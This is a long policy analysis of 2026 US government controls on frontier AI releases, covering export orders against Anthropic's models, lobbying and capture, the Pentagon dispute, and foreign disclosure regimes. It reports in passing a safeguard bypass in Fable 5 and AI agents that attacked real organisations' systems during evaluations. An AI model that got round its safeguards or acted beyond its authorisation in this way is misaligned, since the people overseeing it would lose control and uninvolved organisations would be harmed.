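| Who started the contact | The government, on the day of the order, though it had helped test Fable 5 before launch | OpenAI, about a month before launch |
| Form of the limit | Licence requirement backed by criminal and civil penalties | Request |
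| Evidence shared | Verbal at first; later Anthropic and officials reviewed Amazon's report together | OpenAI showed the government its model; officials cited its general level of capability |
| Length | 18 days, or 14 for approved users of Mythos 5 | 13 days |
| What ended it | New classifier, CAISI tests, commitments to the government | CAISI tests and meetings |

The consequences were milder for OpenAI, which delayed a launch, than for Anthropic, which had to withdraw a product that people were already using. Early cooperation alone does not explain the difference, because Anthropic had cooperated too. It had given the government Fable 5 to test before release and, by one account, had received approval. However, it had no chance to answer the new evidence before the order took effect.

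Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 weaken that suspicion because they show that officials were willing to restrict another developer's model over its cyber capabilities. But they don't rule it out, since the government sent Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request.

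CAISI's part in the Anthropic case is puzzling. When members of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis before the letter, Kessler replied that assessing models was CAISI's job. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong but the model was still too dangerous if they failed. Or its testers may have formed their view only after the order, or Anthropic may have quoted the most flattering part of it. CAISI has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

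### Controlling one company by letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. It normally does this through published rules and lists, but it can also use an is-informed letter to tell one company, in confidence, that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese customers, often before writing a general rule.

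Is-informed letters can be issued quickly because few people have to agree to them. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler told the House committee that they do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter. The letter to Anthropic was sent without interagency review.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, a regulation, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the reported power of these models gives that concern some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the order covered British and Canadian users as well as Chinese ones. The firm found no precedent for using the regulation that way.

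The other provision comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Using it may also require the interagency and public notice process that the act sets out for identifying an emerging technology. On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). They also wanted to know whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before the order, and whether other public models had the same capability.

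The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's country. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens or permanent residents. It is hard to apply to AI products because requests often reach a model through other software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that an American company's internal tools might automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

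### Is using a model an export?

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the customer receives an answer, while the model's weights, source code and design stay with Anthropic and its cloud providers. Lutnick's order makes sense only if giving the customer access still counts as an export, or a "release" of the model's technology.

The bureau's past positions are the best evidence that remote access is not an export. The bureau concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule, in which the bureau explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it does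 not reveal the technology.

Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers that legislators think the bureau lacks that power now. This is weaker evidence, since legislators sometimes write a bill to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

The department's best reply would probably be that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this with its models. On this view, a user receives a little of the technology with every answer, and a determined group of users can collect a lot of it. The essay in the Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source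 code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving someone that version as a deemed export. If the mere possibility of reconstructing the code does not make sharing a program a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a different argument for the government, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. If an answer contains information necessary to build something on the control list, the user does receive that information. This theory fits the danger better, since officials were worried about what Fable 5 might tell an attacker. But Lutnick put controls on the two models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

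Anthropic might also have used an exception for widely disseminated software, but that argument is in tension with the others. If customers never receive the model, it is hard to argue that Anthropic has disseminated it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal authority for the order "plausible" but finds the facts murky. For ordinary customers, the case against the order seems stronger, given the bureau's old opinions. The government probably had a stronger case for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because someone who has the weights and the architecture has the whole model. An order limited to those employees would have left Fable 5 on the market.

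Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the US government on 23 June. It claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The controls ended a week later. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never ruled on the claim.

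### Can a company refuse?

The White House says that testing and meetings are voluntary and that companies alone decide when to release a model. But when Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he replied, as S&P Global reported, that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", and that any developer thinking of bypassing the voluntary process now knows this. Both statements may be legally accurate. No statute required OpenAI to get permission to release GPT-5.6, but Kessler was warning companies about what might happen if they released a model without the government's agreement.

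OpenAI called its decision voluntary, but it also said that limiting the launch was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This suggests that OpenAI did not believe it could ignore the request and release the model to everyone the same day. Two weeks earlier, it had seen its main competitor lose a product overnight. OpenAI also had its own reasons to agree, because officials had supported a broader launch soon if the extra testing raised no concerns, and a delay of about two weeks was bearable.

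Doubts about the law protect companies less than one might expect. A developer that receives an is-informed letter can disobey and risk prosecution, or comply and sue while its competitors serve its customers. Even a successful lawsuit would probably take longer than the 18 days that Anthropic's restrictions lasted. The government can therefore get what it wants from an order that a court might eventually overturn, and a company has to take that into account when deciding how to answer an informal request.

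Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, also saw an informal licensing system with no consistent rules. Their complaint is partly about fairness, because without published criteria or an appeal, a company cannot show that officials treated it worse than a rival. Representative Gregory Meeks similarly objected at Kessler's hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

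Others see more reason for the government to have such a power. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, accepts that voluntary frameworks may need coercive tools behind them to work, but thinks that using one backfired in this case. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the government may have used the wrong tool for a safety measure, and that the order targeted foreigners only because export control was the only tool available. This reading is persuasive because a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would be as useful to a criminal in the United States as to one abroad, so safety concerns alone would have given the government no reason to distinguish between them.

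Mayer Brown points to a more orderly way to use the same law. Once officials have identified the technical features that worry them, the bureau could publish a control in a holding category of its list, so that every developer would know what was restricted. That would answer much of the criticism about unequal treatment, but it would also openly impose a mandatory control on certain models, which the administration says it does not want.

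Neither company argues that the government should stay out of releases altogether. Anthropic wrote on the night of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order met none of those conditions. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can prevent every such jailbreak. OpenAI argued that customer-by-customer approval should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people defending networks. It asked for a repeatable process instead.

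### Since July

No second letter restricting an AI model seems to have become public, but one could have been sent, because is-informed letters are confidential unless someone discloses them. In October, Emil Michael was still threatening uncooperative companies with export controls.

The White House has made at least one further request. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers so that it could first take steps to make sure American systems were secure, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This went further than the June request in one respect, because limiting customers leaves outside experts free to examine a model, while this request would delay the government institute that publishes the most about what such models can do. *The Many Open Questions*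 (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still did not know in October whether the unpublished framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The bureau can also impose the requirement by notifying a particular company. Because the rule controls the chips and does not treat the computing service as an export, it avoids the difficulty in the Anthropic order without resolving it. The same document rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era regulation that would have put some model weights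 on the control list. Without that rule, the department relies on letters like the one of 12 June to restrict models.

Congress could replace them with a defined power. In September, senators from both parties were debating a bill that would let the government block a model it considered unsafe and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court, but they left for the election break without acting on it, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. A House bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let officials order companies to shut down models that endangered lives or the economy. In a letter to California's governor on 15 October, Anthropic proposed that the government should have to get a court order before stopping a model that posed a serious risk, and it opposed any requirement to build switches that disable whole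 models. By 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted the government to be able to halt the development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. Export law does not give the government that power, even on Lutnick's reading, because it applies only when a company gives someone else access to the model or lets its own foreign staff work on it.

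## Do contracts, lobbying and dependence on the firms distort the advice governments get?

When Anthropic proposed in October 2026 that the government should need a court order to stop a dangerous model, it was also lobbying Congress on AI bills and suing the Pentagon. Other frontier developers have mixed interests too, since they tell officials what their models can do while selling models to defence agencies and lobbying on the rules that will apply to them. Officials who depend on these companies for facts may also absorb their views about which dangers matter and what to do about them. There is plenty of evidence that the companies are trying to influence policy, but much less that they have given officials false beliefs. In 2026 some of the best-documented pressure came from the government, which punished one developer for limiting how the military could use its model and removed an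 official who had worked there.

### What capture means

Regulatory capture usually means industry influence that leads to policies against the public interest, and *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in roughly this sense. Capture can happen without bribery or even lying. A developer could report truthfully on every test it ran and still leave officials with the wrong picture, because it chose the tests. Frontier AI meets three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues make capture more likely: the technology changes fast, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

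If companies ask for a lighter rule and get it, that alone does not prove capture, because officials may have agreed for good reasons. To show that advice was distorted, a researcher would have to find officials who believed something that well-informed people with no stake in the matter rejected, and trace that belief to the companies. This is very hard when the conversations are private, so most studies look at channels of influence instead.

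Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about these channels of influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned the capture of the media, and seven mentioned the deference that officials may show to people of high status. The experts mainly feared that AI would go unregulated, or that regulation would be weak or favour some goals over others. The interviews are a reasonable way to find out what specialists worry about, but they cannot show how often such influence occurs.

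*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a newer and more sweeping paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identifies 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common kinds were attempts to shape how people talk about AI, and violations or contentious readings of privacy, copyright and other laws. Companies and governments most often justified these by saying that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest was at stake. The paper treats governments more as accomplices than as victims. This fits the American case fairly well, but a collection of instances of capture is little evidence of how often officials resisted the same pressure.

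Companies can influence the advice governments get on national security in four main ways: steering attention towards certain risks, controlling the information officials receive, lobbying, and exchanging staff with government.

### Which risks get discussed

A company can set the government's agenda without misleading anyone. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was sound, but the order it prompted, Executive Order 14409, covered little besides cyber risk. A true warning about one danger can draw attention away from others, especially if the company with the most to say about them has chosen to talk about something else.

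Officials also choose risks for themselves. In 2025 they dropped loss of control from CAISI's list, although Anthropic and others had long warned about it. They took it up again in October 2026, after AI agents had attacked real organisations that summer. These changes would be hard to explain if the companies had simply been dictating the agenda.

It is also hard to tell who persuaded whom that America must stay ahead of China. The argument suits developers who want fewer restrictions, but Trump and many of his officials seem to believe it anyway.

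### Who supplies the facts

A company can distort what officials know by withholding information. It can also send them more technical material than they can check, which some scholars call information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of information capture in public comments on AI policy. It extracts the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information.

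Businesses did not flood the agencies with evidence. For comments of the same length, they supplied less of it than other commenters did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Citing one's own work was common in every group, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of it. The researchers concluded that there was little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. (They used a Google model to extract the citations and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to classify the harder ones, so even a study of the industry's influence depended on the industry's products. They checked 623 of Claude's classifications by hand and found 620 correct.)

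This result is reassuring about public comments, but frontier developers usually discuss their unreleased models with officials in private. Public comments may also change little. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The 2026 framework for early access did not go through public comment. Officials took the companies' comments on the draft privately, so outsiders had no opportunity to supply the research and legal sources they supply elsewhere.

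Withholding information is probably the more serious problem, and it leaves little evidence. Officials may never learn that a developer decided not to run a test, or ran one and left the result out of a briefing.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, both company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, almost triple its earlier level, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly double, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Over the nine months, the two companies spent about $9.4 million, nearly as much as the $10 million Congress gave CAISI for the whole fiscal year.

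Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than newer AI firms. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, roughly the same as in previous years. These totals include lobbying on other issues, such as copyright and child safety, so they overstate what the companies spend on lobbying about frontier models.

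Published totals for AI companies' lobbying spending differ. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, but the three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a tax-law definition of lobbying, while the other two used the definition in the lobbying statute. Spending is rising quickly on either count. Issue One's *lobbying disclosures reveal big tech spends more than 226000 per day* (2026) counted 324 lobbyists working for six large technology companies in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

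OpenAI's lobbying in the third quarter covered cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models and the oversight of AI safety, among other topics, and its contacts included the White House and the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department also tests OpenAI's models through CAISI, so the company is lobbying the department that tests its models about testing. This is not improper, and OpenAI may well know how to improve the tests. But the department hears far more often from the company than from anyone who would benefit from a harder test.

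The sums spent on lobbying do not measure influence. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that they don't show that a company changed a decision, or even which side of a bill it was on. They may also miss the most effective lobbying, since a few phone calls cost almost nothing. The best example of industry figures changing a frontier AI policy in 2026 is the overnight pressure that reportedly made Trump call off the signing of the early-access order in May.

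Companies and their backers also spend on elections. Two rival networks of political committees spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to an Intercept investigation described in Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). OpenAI's president and some of its investors back Leading the Future, which prefers light regulation. People linked to Anthropic back Public First, which wants stricter rules, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Spending for and against Alex Bores, a New York candidate who had written a state bill to regulate AI, reached $21.3 million.

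The networks spent much less before the general election, about $8.5 million, probably in part because their money had become a liability for candidates. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, around three-quarters said they would be less likely to back a candidate supported by AI political committees.

### People who move between companies and government

In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns four days after he became director of CAISI, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. A conflict of interest was a reasonable concern, because Burns would have overseen tests of models made by his former employer and its competitors, and a generous or harsh judgement of either could have been worth a lot of money.

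The White House could have dealt with that by keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic. Having worked at a frontier developer doesn't seem to disqualify people from working at CAISI either, since its head of AI safety once worked at OpenAI. The director is more senior and more visible, which may explain why Burns was treated differently. But he lost his job about a month after the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a security risk, so it seems at least as likely that the reason was his having worked at Anthropic in particular.

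Staff who move between AI companies and government may bring their old employer's assumptions with them or go easy on a future one. CAISI is exposed to both problems because it has to recruit from the same small pool as the companies. Burns's case adds the problem that, if officials judge testers by which company they came from, testers have a reason to avoid findings that seem to favour a company the White House dislikes.

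### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In July Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In September the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". In a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

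Both sides had a reasonable position. A military cannot easily plan around a tool whose maker may stop it from working, and a company that thinks its product is wrong for a purpose has good reason to say so in the contract. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another developer. Instead, in February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth sent the company two notices designating it a supply chain risk, each under a different statute. The designation stops Pentagon contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work but does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

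Anthropic sued in two courts because two statutes were involved, and the results conflict. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She wrote that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

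On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by the contract. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that honestly enforces its restrictions does not pose the kind of risk that lets the government blacklist it.

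Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary idea of a supply chain risk, that someone will secretly tamper with a product. Anthropic had told the customer about its limits in advance. The majority's best point is that the department has to care whether the model will work, whatever makes it fail. But that concern applies to any supplier that puts conditions on its product, so the ruling may cover a great many contractors.

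Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argued that the department had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, failings the panel had excused because a hearing would not have changed the decision. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's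 Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are thin support for that prediction. Unless the full court steps in, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026 to replace Biden's memorandum on AI, also addresses suppliers that restrict how the government uses their models.

### What the dispute does to advice

The appeals court's majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the full court not to rehear the case, citing the company's statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The majority and the think tank both used what Anthropic had said openly about its models against it, so another developer might conclude that it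 is safer to describe its products as reliable and obedient, even in private.

The Pentagon also plays a large part in consulting developers, through the NSA's decisions on covered models and the warning system that Emil Michael is building. Anthropic is therefore expected to share sensitive information with a department that calls it a risk and is fighting it in court. The NSA's technical staff may well judge Anthropic's models fairly, but a company that wants to limit what it discloses now has a defensible reason to do so.

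The dispute may also have affected the Pentagon's own judgement. A customer that wants to use a model for every lawful purpose has little wish to hear that the model is unfit for some of them, and the Pentagon has now shown suppliers that insisting on limits can hurt them. The defence contracts may therefore distort advice by encouraging developers to oversell their models and by discouraging the Pentagon from asking about the models' weaknesses.

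### How good are the replies?

Defenders of close consultation are largely right that most of the expertise is in the companies, and this is a good reason for officials to keep talking to them. But depending on that expertise also makes it possible for the advice to be distorted. Governments can build a good deal of expertise of their own if they pay for it, as the UK has done with UK AISI.

Rivalry between companies can limit the distortion, because officials can compare their conflicting accounts. The election networks show that the industry is divided on regulation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that is an exaggeration, given who funds Public First. Competitors and partners can also correct each other on facts. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5's safeguards that preceded the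 June export directive, but only because they had access to the model. A rival that has never seen a system cannot contradict its developer's account of it. Companies also have little reason to correct one another where their interests coincide. For example, OpenAI has lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Such sharing could make models safer, but it could also help companies agree on what to tell the government.

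The evidence for independent testing is better. UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra found unauthorised attacks that OpenAI's own test had not, so testing is a real check on what companies say about a model's abilities and safeguards. It is a weaker check on training plans, internal incidents and the security of model weights, because testers usually cannot see them. Testers also depend on the developer for access, and the public benefits little from testing when the government stops publishing the results, as it has with CAISI.

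Some companies have asked for rules that would bind them, which suggests that developers don't lobby only to avoid regulation. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block dangerous models, and POGO acknowledges that some companies favour more oversight. A company may still ask for the rules that suit it best, perhaps because it already complies with them and its smaller rivals do not. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that this is common. It argues that large technology firms have more often exploited existing regulations than sought new ones to shut out competitors. It also warns that a central AI regulator would face pressure from other groups with something to lose, such as lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry. Anthropic's own proposals are mixed, since the company would lose a great deal if officials used the power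 to block its models, but it also opposes any requirement to build switches that disable whole models.

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, stronger ethics and transparency rules, and better access to policymakers for outside groups. These measures would reduce dependence on the companies but would help less in a case like that of Burns, who had the expertise and lost his job anyway. To resist pressure from the White House, testers would also need some legal protection against dismissal and the right to publish their findings, and CAISI does not appear to have either.

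## How do other countries and American states get information from developers?

The US federal government mostly has to ask developers for information about their models. The European Union, China and California have laws that require developers to provide some of it, and New York's will take effect in January 2027. Under these laws, developers mainly provide documents and incident reports. The most detailed public findings about what new models can do come from the UK, where developers have no duty to cooperate.

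| Place | What developers must tell | Who receives it | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Nothing about what a model can do | UK AISI, if the developer agrees | As agreed | None |
| European Union | That a model has passed 10²⁵ training operations or will do so; serious incidents; documents on request | The European Commission's AI Office | Two weeks for the threshold; "without undue delay" for incidents; a set deadline for requests | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
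| California | Serious safety incidents; for large developers, also risks from using models internally | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for most incidents; normally every three months for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents at large developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
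| China | A security assessment and details of the algorithm, for many public services; explanations of training data during inspections | Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices | Around launch, and whenever officials inspect | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory powers over developers, so it cannot demand a model, set a deadline for receiving one or fine a company that stops cooperating. The closest thing to a legal duty is in the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which requires buyers to notify the government before they take over certain AI companies. Officials learn from these notifications who owns a company, but very little about its models.

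Relying on consent left the institute short of time with GPT-6 Astra. It was also a weakness in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers. British officials had no legal right of access, so the companies could not cite one in reply.

The institute's links with the security agencies partly make up for its lack of powers. In February 2025 the government promised closer work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. UK AISI and the NCSC can combine their knowledge of new models and real attacks to judge whether a model would help the attackers the country faces. The NCSC can then warn companies and public bodies without naming the model.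 But GCHQ also breaks into foreign networks, so it has the same conflict of interest as the NSA over software flaws that a model finds, and outsiders cannot see how the British agencies resolve it.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim in vaguer terms in the King's Speech that July. Ministers have since delayed the legislation, and no government bill on frontier models appears to have reached Parliament.

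A short statute could give UK AISI a right to see models before release, which would protect its access if a company or a foreign government changed its mind. The main argument against a statute is that companies now give the institute things a law might not list, such as versions without safeguards, and might start providing only the legal minimum. The law would also be awkward to enforce because most frontier developers are American, and Britain's strongest sanction would be to keep their products out of a fairly small market. A right of access would still be worth having, since the law would not stop companies from giving more than it required.

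### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that a model will pass it. This gives officials some of the early warning that Biden's executive order gave in the United States, though the EU's threshold is a tenth as high.

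Developers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documents, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, they must also run evaluations, including red-teaming, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack. Arab48 points out that the systemic-risk duties also apply to models published under an open licence. The American framework for early access, by contrast, excludes open models.

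The documents go to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission with a role similar to a market regulator's. The AI Act does not cover national security, which remains the responsibility of the EU's member countries. The office may therefore learn that a model is good at cyberattacks but lack the secret intelligence to know who might use it for them. French and German intelligence services, for example, have no automatic right to read the developer's file.

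A code of practice, written by independent experts and published by the EU in July 2025, explains in more detail how to comply. It is voluntary, but companies that follow it have a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's duties. Under the chapter on safety and security, a developer gives the AI Office a framework for managing serious risks and a report on each new model, normally by the time it releases the model in Europe. Under this chapter, deadlines for first reports of incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights.

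The companies that signed the code include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does, so its filings may be harder to compare with its competitors'.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers who inside a company answers for a risk. Signatories to the code must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and assurance, which means checking that the work is done properly. They must describe these roles in the framework they send to the AI Office. An investigator can then find out which executive accepted a risk and whether anyone independent had checked the decision, neither of which can be learned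 by testing the model alone.

### The Commission's first requests

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and fine developers. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which draws on a report by the German outlet Heise.

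The European Commission first used these powers within the month. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, and 29 August was a Saturday.

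Mondaq describes two groups of requests. The first covered safety and security, independent evaluations, and how companies monitor a model once customers are using it. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that all the requests to these companies, some of them Chinese, concerned safety and security. Mondaq's account is more specific, so probably far fewer than 30 companies had to answer the security questions.

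It is not entirely clear whether the requests were binding. Mondaq says they were, but Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In the part of the Act that deals with finished AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if its reply is incorrect or misleading. Under the stricter provisions on general-purpose models, the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply with a request for information or gives an incomplete answer. Developers that did not answer fully therefore probably risked a fine, whatever the letters were titled, though no court has ruled on this.

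The safety questions seem to have followed from the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the AI Office wrote to both companies after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen's description of those requests closely matches Mondaq's first group, so they are probably the same.

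Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Its rules do not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents were taking part in evaluations, so a company could argue that the AI Office has no right to ask what happened. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test arguably meets that description once an agent reaches a real company's network. Some of the models were also already on sale. Virkkunen takes the broad view that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the narrow view prevailed, the EU would have little power to ask about a developer's most advanced models while only the developer's staff were using them.

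In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and it does not seem to have opened a formal case against anyone since. It is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' claims, and has been in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about these environments. It has a panel of 60 scientific experts and has appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels may matter as much as the requests, because employees can tell officials what to ask developers.

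### California, New York and Illinois

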